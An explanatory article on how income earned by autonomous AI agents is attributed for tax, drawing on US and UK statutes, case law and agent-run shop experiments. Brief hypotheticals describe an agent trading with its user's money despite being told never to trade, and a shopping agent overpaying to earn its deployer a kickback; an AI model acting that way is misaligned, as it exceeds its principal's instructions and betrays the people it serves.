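# Who Pays Tax When an Autonomous AI Agent Earns and Spends Money

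## The problem and four example cases

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal over many steps and can take actions, such as making contracts, selling or paying, without someone approving each one. Since 2025, companies have let such agents run shops, recruit staff and spend from real accounts. The money the agents bring in is income to somebody, and most countries tax income. But income tax falls on persons, meaning humans and organisations the law treats as persons, and an AI agent is neither.

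Four things must be in place before anyone owes income tax. The first is income, such as the price a customer pays for a logo. The second is a taxpayer, the person charged with the tax, who may differ from whoever collects it (such as an employer that withholds it from wages) or finally bears its cost. The third is a set of rules on deductions, the costs the taxpayer may subtract, because a business is taxed on its profit, not its revenue. The fourth is a return, the form on which the taxpayer reports the figures and takes responsibility for their accuracy.

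An AI agent complicates the second of these most. A logo that sells for $200 and costs $20 to make leaves a profit of $180 whether a designer or a program made it. But tax rates, allowances, filing duties and the tax authority's power to seize property all apply to a particular person, so the authority can do little to tax the $180 until it knows who that person is.

### Why software cannot be the taxpayer

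US federal tax law does not include software in its definition of a taxpayer. In govinfo's *Internal Revenue Code*, the official text of the federal tax statute, section 7701(a)(14) defines "taxpayer" as "any person subject to any internal revenue ...". Section 7701(a)(1) defines "person" to mean and include "an individual, a trust, estate, partnership, association, company or corporation". The table of contents in Tax Notes' *Internal Revenue Code of 1986* likewise lists a tax on individuals in section 1 and a tax on corporations in section 11.

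A lawyer might still argue that an agent belongs on the list, because the words "mean and include" do not read like a closed list and the definitions do not apply where they would plainly defeat the purpose of a provision. The broadest term is probably "partnership", which covers any unincorporated organisation through which someone carries on a business. But a partnership has partners, whom the same definition describes as its members, and a single program has no members. Several people who run an agent together for profit may well form a partnership, but then the people are the partners and the agent is a thing they use. Assaf Harpaz, a law professor at the University of Georgia, also concludes that even the most advanced AI models fall outside the income tax, because they are neither individuals nor business entities, in an abstract that appears in TaxProf Blog's *Harpaz Presents “Taxing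 AI” at Mizzou Law Tax Policy Colloquium*.

An agent's earnings do not escape tax just because the agent cannot owe it. Section 61 of the Code counts as gross income all income "from whatever source derived", which includes a sale made by software. Some Americans have tried to avoid tax by arguing that they are not "persons" under section 7701. *Anti-tax law evasion schemes*, a catalogue of such arguments from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS, the federal tax authority), calls this one "a tortured misreading of the Code". An owner who reported nothing because "the agent earned it" would have little more success. The remaining question is which of the people and companies around the agent owe the tax.

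UK law reaches the same result by a slightly different route. The Income Tax (Trading and Other Income) Act 2005 makes the person "receiving or entitled to the profits" of a trade liable for the tax on them, and the Interpretation Act 1978 extends "person" to bodies of persons, corporate or unincorporate. Companies pay corporation tax instead. Software is not a person receiving profits, even when money reaches a wallet it controls. The UK wording also links the profit to a person, through receipt or entitlement, while the American definitions do not. In the United States that link comes mostly from court decisions, especially the assignment of income doctrine, which taxes income to whoever earns it or controls its source.

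As of early December 2026, the IRS appears to have issued no guidance on AI agents as taxpayers. Its recent documents on AI cover other subjects. In February, the IRS (2026) issued an internal manual section that sets requirements for its own development and use of AI. In Alert 2026-19, reported by CFO Brew, it reminded tax professionals to check AI-generated material for errors before relying on it. Anyone who has to file a return for an agent's earnings this year must therefore work from general rules that legislators and judges wrote with people and companies in mind.

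### How an agent can hold money

Saying that an agent "holds" money is shorthand for saying that it has the practical ability to trigger a payment. Who owns the money is a separate question, and the answer depends a good deal on the kind of account.

In the simplest arrangement, the agent can use the card or account of its user, the person who sets its task and for whom it acts. OpenAI launched such a product, ChatGPT Wallet, in November 2026. Its agents can pay merchants for the user, but the user must approve every purchase (Wagman, 2026, *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*). *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (Axios, 2026) reports that Visa and OpenAI are building a looser system, in which users set spending caps, limits on merchants and approval requirements in advance, so that the agent can eventually complete a purchase without a manual checkout.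 Wagman expects approval of single purchases to disappear, and thinks it should, because an agent that needs it is only a faster checkout button. That change would matter a great deal for disputes over bad purchases but much less for income tax, because the card and the money behind it belong to the user whether or not the user approves each purchase.

A business can do the same by giving the agent a corporate card or online access to its bank account. The bank's customer is still the company, which had to identify itself to open the account. An agent could not have opened the account alone, because banks ask for identity documents and company registrations, and Xu (2026) notes in *The Agent Economy* that agents lack the legal status to obtain them. Xu writes that every action an agent takes today ultimately depends on a human who holds the legal identity, the bank account or the keys.

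A digital wallet on a blockchain (a shared ledger that many computers keep in step) starts with a pair of linked numbers, a public key and a private key. Anyone can send funds to an address derived from the public key. To move those funds, the holder of the private key uses it to sign the transfer digitally, and the network checks the signature against the public key. The network does not check a name, passport or company number. A program can generate a pair of keys in a fraction of a second and start receiving payments immediately, often in stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to hold a steady value against a currency such as the dollar.

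In most set-ups a person also has the private key, or can get it from the machine that runs the agent, so the wallet is much like a bank account. If the key exists only where no human can read it, only the agent can move the money. Xu proposes, but does not document, an economy of agents that pay for their own computing and energy from what they earn. Agents that can pay in crypto may still be shut out of ordinary commerce. *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto* (Daodu, 2026) reported in October that Amazon and JPMorgan were blocking them.

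### Agents that have earned and spent real money

The best-documented early example is a small shop in the San Francisco office of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Project Vend*, Anthropic's June 2025 report, describes how the company and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation firm, had a Claude model run the shop for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office chat system. Its instructions began "You are the owner of a vending machine", but this was only a role and gave it no property. Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler, and its staff restocked the shop. Customers paid through Venmo, a payment app, though for a while Claudius directed them to an account that did not exist. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and the shop lost money. The report does not name the holder of the Venmo account or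 mention tax.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the follow-up report from December, describes a more successful second phase, with newer models, better tools and additional machines in New York and London. By the end, weeks at a loss had become rare. Claudius could now create payment links to collect money from customers, but Anthropic still gave it no way to pay suppliers, so a human had to step in before each purchase. The report gives few sales figures. One, revenue of $2,649.20 towards a quarterly target of $15,000, comes from a message by a second AI agent that served as Claudius's manager. The same message puts the remaining gap at $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low, so figures like these would need checking before being used on a tax return. This report does not discuss tax either.

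In April 2026 Andon Labs moved on to a proper shop. It signed a three-year lease on a storefront in San Francisco and put an agent called Luna in charge, according to Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), a digest of reporting by Business Insider, SFGate and others, adds that Luna received a corporate credit card and $100,000. Good Morning America's early figures were about $2,000 in sales, $15,000 spent on stock, and rent of about $7,500 a month. By September the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000, and revenue was far below the cost of running the AI model.

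How far Luna runs the shop is open to argument. *On Running a Real Business*, a post Luna generated, lists a bank account among the agent's tools and states that most daily decisions happen without human input. SFGate's reporter found that humans still had to rubber-stamp whatever Luna decided, and one of the clerks described the job as almost running the store alongside an AI with a checklist. This disagreement hardly matters for tax, because Andon Labs signed the lease, supplied the card and is the legal employer of the shop's two original workers, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*. On those facts the natural taxpayer is Andon Labs, or whatever company it uses for the shop, even if Luna chose all the stock.

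The firm's café in Stockholm, run by an agent called Mona, comes closest to touching on tax. Mona had a budget of about $21,000. By mid-May 2026, roughly a month after opening, the café had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000, according to Associated Press figures in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026). In November it was still not making a profit. It made fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many days the bill for the AI model equalled or exceeded the takings, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026).

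Business Today (2026) reported that Mona had filed the paperwork for Swedish tax registration. The article deserves some caution because it also repeated a report that the café was profitable, which the Associated Press figures contradict. Even if Mona did file the paperwork, that would not make it a taxpayer, just as an accountant who files a client's form does not become liable for the client's tax. A tax inspector would naturally start with Vectorview AB, the Swedish company that the café's website names as its operator, a detail repeated in The Northern Voices' *When Your Boss Is a Bot*.

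None of these businesses has made anyone much taxable profit, which may be one reason tax has come up so little. But the model is already a large expense, and it also matters who owns a loss, because a taxpayer can often set it against other income. More experiments are likely, since Andon Labs announced in September that it was opening its platform, Pion, to outsiders. They can join a waiting list to hand a business over to agents with access to email, phone and banking.

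### Four cases

The usual answer is that the person or company behind the agent pays the tax. This is whoever set the agent to work, owns what it sells and can take the money out. Income from a vending machine likewise belongs to its owner, even when the machine sells while the owner is asleep. The four invented cases in this section are ordered by how hard that answer is to apply, starting with the easiest.

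Case 1 concerns Ana, a US resident whose agent sells design work. The agent finds the clients, makes the designs and sends the invoices, and the clients pay into Ana's own account. In a year the agent takes in $100,000 and spends $30,000, leaving $70,000. Ana is the obvious taxpayer, but US law normally taxes pay for services to the person who performs them, and here almost all the work is done by an agent that is not a person.

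In Case 2, a company deploys an agent that sells services to the public. This company, the deployer, starts the agent, offers it to customers, and pays a model provider to use the underlying AI model. The deployer would presumably owe tax on its fees less its costs, and the model provider would owe tax on what the deployer pays it. The number of parties involved in each sale complicates this. The model provider's system may do most of the valuable work, and a customer who tells the agent to earn money may have a better claim to the proceeds than the deployer.

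In Case 3, an agent runs the whole business of a limited liability company, a legal entity that can own property and make contracts in its own name. The agent picks the products, agrees terms with suppliers and pays the bills, and no human takes part from month to month. The taxpayer is easier to identify here because the company exists in law, although US income tax rules often disregard a company with a single owner and tax the owner instead. The difficulty is that someone has to sign the return and answer the tax authority's letters, and the company may have no human who knows what it did last year.

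In Case 4, there is no account holder. An agent alone controls the private key to its wallet, earns stablecoins for small online jobs and spends them on hosting, the rented computers on which it runs. The hosting firm owes tax on what it receives, as any supplier does, but has no claim to the wallet's balance. Whoever launched the agent is still the first person to consider as the taxpayer. But that person can no longer withdraw the money and may never benefit from it, and the wallet has no name attached. If nobody can trace the launcher either, the result is an unowned agent, meaning one that holds money but that nobody can be shown to own, direct or benefit from.

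## Deciding whose income it is: the user, the deployer or the model provider

The user, the deployer and the model provider may each have a claim to the money an AI agent earns. Attribution means deciding which of them an item of income belongs to for tax purposes. Judges have developed most of the attribution rules case by case, often relying on agency law, which governs people who act for others.

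### Tool or legal agent

In agency law, a legal agent is a person who acts on behalf of another person, called the principal. The word "agent" in "AI agent" comes from computer science and has no legal effect. The standard American reference is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of the case law. Under section 1.01, the relationship begins when the principal shows that they want the other person to act on their behalf and under their control, and the other person agrees. The legal agent then owes the principal a duty of loyalty.

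Software fits this definition badly. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) points out that a program, unlike a human, never agrees to work under anyone's control, and that the law cannot discipline it with financial or criminal penalties. A comment to section 1.04 of the Restatement likewise states that a computer program can be neither a principal nor a legal agent, and that programs are for now "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". On this reading, an AI agent that sells logos is legally a tool of the person using it.

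Some scholars disagree. Kolt notes in *Governing AI Agents* (2025) that the comment's words "at present" leave room for a different rule later, and that the comment cites only one article in support. Matthew Scherer has argued that agency law could cope with programs because it already allows for legal agents who use discretion and sometimes disobey. Shawn Bayern thinks applying agency law would needlessly complicate the law's response when an algorithm does something unexpected. One compromise is to apply agency law more readily the more autonomous the program is. Simon Chesterman objects that agency law is least useful for the most autonomous programs, because a principal is not responsible for acts beyond the legal agent's authority. Responsibility would then fall on the AI system, which cannot bear it.

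Contract law has avoided most of this argument. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every US state except New York has adopted, uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts or responds without review by an individual. Under section 14, such programs can form a contract even if no individual knew what they did or read the terms. Despite the name, the drafters regarded an electronic agent as a tool of the person who uses it. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also protects these contracts if the program's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. But neither statute settles which person that is when one company runs the agent and someone else gives it instructions.

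Courts and companies are still working out who an AI agent's income belongs to. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian case in which the airline argued that its chatbot was in effect a separate legal entity, responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible. The paper also quotes Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, in which the company warned investors that it is unclear when an AI agent's actions would bind the user or the business that deploys it.

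Most proposals for reform concern harm, not income. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, in a 2024 article on what they call "risky agents without intentions", would apply objective standards such as reasonable care, so that people who use AI cannot escape liability just because a program has no intentions. Kolt wants better information about what agents do and rules that divide liability among those who design, operate and use them. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of such work, includes a call to amend agency law to recognise programs as agents.

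Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh describe two possible systems in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025). One would register every agent to an identified person who answers for all its actions. The other would give agents legal personhood and assets that a court could seize. They see a problem with registration, because the law seldom holds people liable for what they could not foresee or prevent, and users' instructions are becoming as general as "go make $1 million".

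Whether an AI agent is treated as a tool or a legal agent usually makes no difference to income tax. The $100,000 goes on Ana's return either way, because her design agent's sales are her sales if it is a tool, and what it earns for her is her income if it is her legal agent. A human legal agent would owe tax on any commission, but the software receives none, and whatever Ana pays to use it goes to a company that is already a taxpayer.

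The choice could matter when the user and the deployer are different people, since either might count as the person who "uses" the program. It could also matter when the agent does something it had no authority to do.

### Salaries and bonds

The assignment of income doctrine began with *Lucas v. Earl* (1930). CALI's *Progressivity and Assignment of Income*, a chapter of a free law textbook, reprints the opinion. Guy Earl, a California lawyer, signed a contract with his wife in 1901 that made everything either of them earned their joint property. When the government taxed him on all of his salary and fees for 1920 and 1921, he argued that half was hers from the moment it was paid. The Supreme Court assumed that the contract was valid but still held him taxable on all of it. Justice Holmes wrote that the law would not attribute the fruits to "a different tree from that on which they grew".

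Earl could hardly have meant to avoid income tax, because he signed the contract more than a decade before the modern federal income tax existed. The Court still refused to make exceptions for innocent motives. Splitting income can save a lot of tax when tax rates rise with income. In CALI's simplified example, one person with $210,000 of taxable income owes $50,000, while three people who each have $70,000 owe $21,000 in total. An agent could easily split income this way by sending each payment to a different relative's wallet. Under *Earl*, this would not reduce the tax of the person who earned the money.

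No human designed the logo, but Ana can claim to have earned its price on the same grounds as Earl. Holmes observed that Earl was the only party to the contracts under which he earned his fees, and Ana's clients likewise agreed to pay her. She also supplied the agent and pays its costs. No other person did the work, so nobody else can claim to have earned the fee by doing it.

The rule for income from property is clearer still. In *Helvering v. Horst* (1940), a father owned a bond and gave his son the right to an interest payment shortly before it was due. The Court taxed the father because he still controlled the bond, and said it would have done the same if he had used the interest to pay a grocer. In *Blair v. Commissioner* (1937), by contrast, Edward Blair was entitled to the income of a trust for life and gave his children fixed shares of that entitlement for as long as it lasted. The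 Court taxed the children because they now owned part of the source of the income. So if Ana gives her brother next month's takings, she still owes the tax. If she gives him the whole business, including its contracts, accounts and the right to run the agent, later income from its sales is probably his.

Control alone does not make someone the owner. In *Poe v. Seaborn* (1930), the government wanted to tax a husband in Washington, where spouses own their earnings in common, on all of the couple's income. It argued that he managed the property so freely that he was in effect its owner. The Court disagreed because he managed it as agent for both spouses, and it held that each could report half. The case is relevant to AI agents, which may control an account day to day without any right to what is in it.

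### The client who paid tax on the lawyer's share

The decision closest to the AI problem is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Commissioner of Internal Revenue v. Banks* (2005). John Banks lost his job at the California Department of Education in 1986, sued for discrimination and settled for $464,000. He paid $150,000 of this to his lawyer, who had agreed to work for a share of whatever Banks won. In the companion case, Sigitas Banaitis, a former bank executive, received $4,864,547, and the defendants paid another $3,864,012 directly to his lawyer. Neither man reported the lawyer's share as income, and the Court held that both should have.

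Under Justice Kennedy's opinion, the ordinary test is whether the taxpayer has complete dominion over the income. Someone who has signed the income away in advance may never have that dominion, so the test becomes who kept control of the asset that produced the income. In both cases the asset was the legal claim, which the client controlled throughout. The lawyer could choose tactics, but only the client could decide whether to settle.

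The clients replied that the lawyers' skill had also produced the money, so the arrangement was more like a partnership. The Court answered that a lawyer is a legal agent regardless of skill. In the full opinion, as reproduced by FindLaw, Kennedy compares the lawyer to a salesman on commission and concludes that "the gain realized by the agent's efforts is income to the principal", even when the lawyer uses independent judgment without supervision. Most arguments that an AI agent is too autonomous for its income to belong to anyone else fail for the same reason, since an agent can work independently and still produce income that belongs to its principal.

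The Department of Justice's reply brief in *Commissioner v. Banks* illustrated the point with an unknown author who gets a $1 million book contract, thanks largely to a leading literary agent who takes 10%. The author has gross income of $1 million, not $900,000, and may deduct the $100,000 commission to the extent the Code allows.

That last condition is why Banks and Banaitis went to court. They were subject to the Alternative Minimum Tax, a parallel calculation that allowed no deduction for their legal fees. *Misassigning Income* (Cohen, 2005) calculates that Banks would owe $126,420 on a settlement of which he kept $314,000, an effective rate of just over 40% when the top rate was 28%. Congress changed the rule for many employment and civil rights cases in 2004, too late to help either man.

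Cohen, a Georgetown law professor who had filed his own brief in the case, thinks the Court got the law wrong. In his view, the client's claim and the lawyer's labour together produced the settlement, so the lawyer's share was pay for the lawyer's work, and the client had never earned it and could not assign it. He also shows that the IRS is inconsistent. It lets a landowner and a tenant farmer who split the proceeds of a crop 30 to 70 each report only their own share, but it expects an author who splits the proceeds of a book 80 to 20 with a literary agent to report everything. Cohen found no statute, regulation or ruling that explains the difference.

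Brant Hellwig, who had urged the Court to rule for the government, agrees with the result but not the reasoning. In the abstract of *The Supreme Court's Casual Use of the Assignment of Income Doctrine*, he argues that the Court did not need the doctrine to hold the clients taxable. He thinks that applying it to an ordinary commercial deal confused the question of whether a person has income at all with the question of whether a person has tried to shift it to someone else.

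Neither criticism matters much in Ana's case. Cohen's argument depends on a second person whose labour earned part of the money, and Ana's agent is not a person. Hellwig's objection hardly applies, because Ana sold designs and received the price without assigning her income to anyone. A better objection is that *Banks* relied on the lawyer's legal duty to serve the client, and software has no such duty. But if that makes the agent only a tool, it is even harder to say that part of the income belongs to someone else.

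Cohen's criticism is stronger in Case 2, where several real companies contribute to one sale and each could claim to have earned part of the price. *Banks* is still the law, so the whole price is likely to be gross income of the principal in the sale, but it is difficult to identify which company that is.

### An ordered test

No American court appears to have decided whose income an AI agent's earnings are. Four questions follow from the older decisions, and it makes sense to ask them in this order:

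1. Who owns the contract or other asset that produces the income?
2. Who can direct the agent, or stop it?
3. Who can withdraw the money?
4. Who bears the losses?

Ownership comes first because it decided *Horst*, *Blair* and *Seaborn*, and because *Banks* depended on control of the client's own claim. For a sale, the test is usually who promised to deliver the work and who could sue for the price. The obvious evidence is the terms of service, the invoice and the name shown at checkout. If these identify the same party, the remaining questions mainly test whether that party really owns the income. It may not, such as when a company holds a contract only as a nominee for someone else.

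The power to direct or stop the agent can show that someone other than the formal owner is the real owner. In *Corliss v. Bowers* (1930), which Cohen also discusses, a man had transferred property to a trust but kept the right to revoke it. The Court taxed him on the trust's income as if he still owned the property. A deployer that assigns its customer contracts to a friend but can take them back at any time would probably be taxed on the income from them too. A model provider can cut off access to its model, but this is an ordinary supplier's power and gives it no right to the agent's income, just as an electricity company that can cut off a shop has no right to the shop's takings.

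Access to the money is good evidence of whose income it is, but it ranks below ownership and direction because people can arrange for payment to go almost anywhere. Banaitis owed tax on money that went directly to his lawyer. However, in *Commissioner v. First Security Bank of Utah* (1972), which CALI summarises, the Court refused to tax a bank on insurance commissions that it could not legally receive, and thought it fairer to tax the party that did receive them.

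The person who bears the agent's losses is often the owner of its business, but not always. A hosting firm with an unpaid bill has also lost money, but it doesn't own the agent's business. Losses are therefore most useful for identifying the owner when the other evidence is evenly balanced.

Congress could replace all this with a statute, perhaps one that taxes deployers on whatever their agents earn, but the limits of its power to do so are uncertain. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court upheld a tax that attributed the income of foreign companies to their American shareholders. But Zhang points out in *The Forgotten Income-Attribution Power* that four justices criticised the majority's reasoning. In the UK, the inquiry would start with the statutory test of who receives or is entitled to the income, and would probably lead to the same person in most ordinary cases.

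### Applying the test to Cases 1 and 2

Ana passes every part of the test. She is the seller in her client contracts, she can switch the agent off, the money goes into her own account, and she pays the costs. The whole $100,000 is therefore her gross income.

The answer would be different if Ana had built the agent at work and her employer had signed the clients. The employer would then have the sales income, and Ana would have her salary. If Ana merely told the clients to send 40% of each fee to her sister, the whole fee would still be Ana's income, and she would have made a gift out of it.

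Whether the income belongs to the deployer depends on what the deployer sells. If a company's agent translates documents for the public, the fee is the company's income, because the customer buys the translation from the company, which sets the terms, collects the money and gives refunds for bad work. The model provider may have supplied nearly all the skill, but it sold access to a model and has no contract with the customer.

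The same company might offer an agent that finds work for its users. If a user asks it to sell illustrations and the buyers contract with the user, the income from those sales is the user's, and the company earns only its fee.

Many services will probably fall between these two. The terms might name the user as the seller while the deployer sets the prices, holds all the money in one account and can close users' accounts when it likes. Ownership would then suggest that the income is the user's, while direction and access to the money would suggest that it is the deployer's. Who bears the losses could settle it. If the deployer covers refunds and unpaid invoices with its own money, it looks like the real seller, and the user looks more like a supplier it pays. If the user has to cover them, the terms are probably right that the user is the seller.

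The deployer can also have income that the user never sees. Riedl and Desai describe a shopping agent that finds an item for $425 from one seller and $450 from another, and buys it for $450 because the deployer has a deal with that seller. A human legal agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. If the seller pays the deployer $15 for the sale, the $15 is the deployer's income. The user overpaid by $25 and has no income from the sale.

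### Splitting a payment of $100

Suppose a customer pays $100 for a piece of work. The deployer keeps $20, the model provider gets $10 and the user gets $70. What each party reports on its tax return depends on who contracted with the customer, even if the parties think of themselves as sharing the $100.

If the user is the seller, the user has gross income of $100 and can normally deduct the $30 paid to the deployer as a business cost. The deployer reports the $30 and deducts the $10 it pays for the model. If the deployer is the seller, the deployer reports the full $100 and deducts the $70 paid to the user and the $10 paid to the provider. A model provider could also be the seller, perhaps through a marketplace under its own name, and pay the other two directly.

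| Seller to the customer | User | Deployer | Model provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | $100 − $30 = $70 | $30 − $10 = $20 | $10 |
| Deployer | $70 | $100 − $80 = $20 | $10 |
| Model provider | $70 | $20 | $100 − $90 = $10 |

Each cell shows a party's gross income minus its payments to the other two parties. The provider's costs, such as electricity and chips, would reduce its profit further.

Each party's profit is the same in every row, and the profits always add up to $100. But total gross income is $140 if the user is the seller, $180 if the deployer is and $190 if the model provider is. The amount above $100 is not taxed twice as long as every payment is deductible, because one party's deduction matches another party's income.

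A user who earns money now and then, without running a business, may not be able to deduct the $30. At a tax rate of 24%, that user would owe $24 on the full $100 instead of $16.80 on $70. The $24 is about 34% of the $70 the user kept. The taxpayer in *Banks* had the same problem with a larger sum. Such a user would much prefer the deployer to be the seller, because then only $70 counts as the user's income.

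The parties might instead claim to be partners, so that each reports only a share of the profit. A percentage split would not be enough. The government's brief in *Banks* quotes a treatise under which at least two people must have an interest in the business as proprietors. A user and a deployer who jointly own the customer contracts, make decisions together and share losses might qualify, but an ordinary user who has clicked "accept" on a deployer's terms almost certainly would not. Cohen's crop-sharing example gives users another argument for reporting only their own share, but relying on it after *Banks* would be risky.

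### Income the principal forbade or did not know about

Agents sometimes exceed their instructions, which can greatly affect liability. Riedl and Desai give the example of a human legal agent who may spend up to $100 on a delivery but spends $150. If the agent had no authority to spend the extra $50, the agent has to cover it. Software cannot pay, so somebody else must bear such a loss. How much the loss reduces taxable profit is a separate question.

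It is usually easier to decide whose income a gain is. Suppose Ana has told her agent never to trade, but it takes $5,000 from her account, buys and sells tokens, and returns $7,000. The $2,000 is her gain because she owned the money both before and after the trades. Even if agency law applied, a principal who learns of an unauthorised deal and keeps the benefit has generally ratified it, which means the deal is treated as if it had been authorised from the start. Ana owes the tax even if she did not know about the trades, just as a person owes tax on interest from a forgotten savings account, although an honest mistake may reduce or remove the penalties for failing to report the income.

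An agent's unauthorized gain is easier to attribute to a taxpayer when the agent is software than when it is a person. In another of Riedl and Desai's examples, a buyer's human agent buys 100 widgets for $9,000, bills the buyer $10,000 and keeps the difference. The agent has income of $1,000 and the buyer has none. An AI agent cannot legally own money, so if it overcharges in the same way, the $1,000 normally ends up with the user, the deployer or some other person. Whoever has the use of the money is the natural taxpayer.

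Income from crime is taxable too. *James v. United States* (1961) concerned a union official who, with an accomplice, had embezzled more than $738,000 from the union and an insurance company and had reported none of his share. The Supreme Court overruled *Commissioner v. Wilcox* (1946), which had held that embezzled money was not income because the thief had to give it back. It held instead that a person has income when they gain control of money "without the consensual recognition, express or implied, of an obligation to repay" and with no restriction on how to use it. An embezzler, unlike a borrower, recognises no such obligation. The Court also accepted that a thief who repays the money may deduct it in the year of repayment. James escaped conviction for tax evasion because the rule was new, so he could hardly have broken it wilfully.

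A user who orders an agent to run a scam therefore owes tax on the proceeds and must also repay the victims. The same applies to a user who did not order the scam but finds $3,000 of its proceeds and keeps the money. If that user instead returns the money promptly and in the same year, there is probably no income to tax, because the user has recognised the duty to repay.

The law is less clear if the money sits unnoticed in the user's account past the end of the year. The IRS could argue that the user had full control of it. The user could reply that James took the money deliberately, while an account holder who didn't know about the money hadn't taken it. No reported decision seems to settle the point for an AI agent. The safest course is for the user to return the money on discovering it and record the date.

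The deployer does not owe tax on the proceeds of a user's scam merely because its software carried out the scam. It owes tax on its fee and on any proceeds it keeps. *James* is harder to apply if the stolen tokens are in a wallet that only the agent can open, because no person has gained control of them.

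## When a company, trust or DAO runs the agent

In Case 3, a limited liability company (LLC) owns the business that the AI agent runs. The LLC holds the contracts and the bank account, so under the ordered test the income belongs to the LLC. But US tax law requires some companies' income to be reported on someone else's return. A court may find that the company is a sham, or that it acts only as its owner's legal agent. More often, the Treasury's classification rules disregard the company.

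### Companies that do whatever their owner wants

The leading case on companies with a single shareholder is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Moline Properties, Inc. v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (1943). In 1928 Uly Thompson transferred mortgaged land in Florida to a new company at his lender's suggestion. The company did very little. It kept no books and never had a bank account, but in 1934 it rented out part of the land as a parking lot for $1,000. When it sold land in 1935 at a gain of more than $5,000, the money went into Thompson's own account. He then tried to move the gain onto his own tax return, arguing that the company was a fiction.

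The Court held that the gain belonged to the company. A company is a separate taxpayer if its purpose amounts to business activity or if it later carries on a business, and someone who chooses a company for its advantages has to accept the tax that comes with it. The main exception is a company that is "a sham or unreal". Little business activity is needed, since the parking lease alone counted as "an unambiguous business venture". A company whose agent sells to customers every day would easily qualify.

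Air Reduction, a producer of industrial gases, tried a different argument in the U.S. Supreme Court case *National Carbide Corp. v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (1949). Its contracts with its wholly owned subsidiaries called them its legal agents and required them to hand over all profit above 6% of their share capital. The three subsidiaries in the case had earned nearly $4.5 million, but they reported only $1,350 of income between them because their share capital totaled just $22,500.

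The Court taxed the subsidiaries on all of it. The parent's control, however detailed, made no difference because a sole shareholder nearly always decides what its company does. The subsidiaries' duty to hand over the profit made no difference either, because under the assignment of income doctrine an agreement to hand over income does not change who earned it.

Both points apply to AI agents. A corporation is a taxpayer whether its shareholder or software makes all its decisions. If the agent transfers each day's revenue to the founder's wallet, the corporation still owes tax on its profit, and the founder has probably also received a dividend.

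*National Carbide* did leave room for a company that really is its owner's legal agent. The Court listed six considerations:

- whether the company operates in the owner's name and for the owner's account
- whether its actions bind the owner
- whether it passes on the money it receives
- whether the income comes from the owner's employees and assets
- whether the relationship depends on the owner's shareholding
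- whether its business consists of a legal agent's normal duties

Lower courts disagreed about how to apply this list, especially the fifth item, because a shareholder can always change or end the relationship. The U.S. Supreme Court returned to the list in *Commissioner v. Bollinger* (1988). Jesse Bollinger was building apartments in Lexington, Kentucky, where state law capped interest at 7% for non-corporate borrowers. An insurer was willing to lend $1,075,000 at 8%, so Bollinger formed a corporation, Creekside, Inc., to borrow the money and hold title to the property. The next day he signed an agreement making it his legal agent. He and his partners later used the same method for other buildings. They reported the buildings' losses on their own returns, but the IRS argued that the losses belonged to the corporation.

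The Court ruled for Bollinger and replaced the six factors, at least for cases like his, with three conditions. First, when the corporation acquires an asset, a written agreement must be in place stating that it is acting as a legal agent for that asset. Second, the corporation must act only as a legal agent in all its dealings with the asset. Third, it must present itself as a legal agent to everyone else involved. The IRS had also wanted to require a fee and arm's-length dealing, but the Court pointed out that agency law allows unpaid friends and relatives to be legal agents. In a document released in January 2025, the IRS still relied on both decisions to conclude that a foreign subsidiary was not its parent's legal agent.

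Suppose an online marketplace accepts only corporations as sellers, so Ana forms one to hold the account that her design agent uses. She could try to keep the income on her own return by following *Bollinger*, with an agreement signed on the first day and invoices that name her as the seller. Her argument is weaker than Bollinger's because his corporation only held title and borrowed, while hers would appear in every sale. It would probably fail if her agent, which writes the invoices, put the corporation's name on them instead of hers. Ana also cannot wait until the end of the year and then choose the treatment with the lower tax, which was the IRS's concern in *Bollinger* and one the Court shared.

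### The classification rules, step by step

Thompson and Bollinger had to argue about their companies because both companies were corporations. Since 1997, the owners of most other businesses have been able to choose how those businesses are treated for federal income tax.

The first step is to decide whether there is an entity. Under the eCFR's *Classification of organizations for federal tax purposes*, this is a question of federal tax law, and the answer can differ from the one under state law. People who carry on a business together and divide the profits may create an entity without filing any documents, but people who only share expenses, such as neighbours who dig a ditch to drain their land, do not.

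The second step is to separate trusts, which have their own rules, from business entities. According to Tax Notes' *Business entities; definitions*, a business entity with two or more members is either a corporation or a partnership, while one with a single owner is either a corporation or a disregarded entity, which the income tax treats as part of its owner.

The third step identifies the businesses that cannot choose their tax classification. A company incorporated under a state's corporation law is always a corporation, and so are banks, insurers and certain foreign companies. Every other business, including almost every LLC, is an "eligible entity". According to the eCFR's *Classification of certain business entities*, a domestic eligible entity is by default disregarded if it has a single owner and a partnership if it has two or more members. Either kind can elect to be a corporation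 by filing Form 8832. The election can take effect up to 75 days before the filing date or up to 12 months after it, and an entity that changes its status by election usually cannot change it again for 60 months.

None of these steps depends on who manages the business. An LLC that an AI agent runs alone therefore has the same status as one its owner runs. Suppose the company in Case 3 makes a profit of $100,000 and Ben owns all or part of it.

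| Status of the company | Who owes income tax on the $100,000 | Main return |
|---|---|---|
| LLC with one owner, no election | Ben | Ben's Form 1040, with Schedule C |
| LLC with several owners, no election | Each owner, on a share | The LLC's Form 1065, with a Schedule K-1 for each owner |
| Corporation, by law or by election | The corporation | The corporation's Form 1120 |

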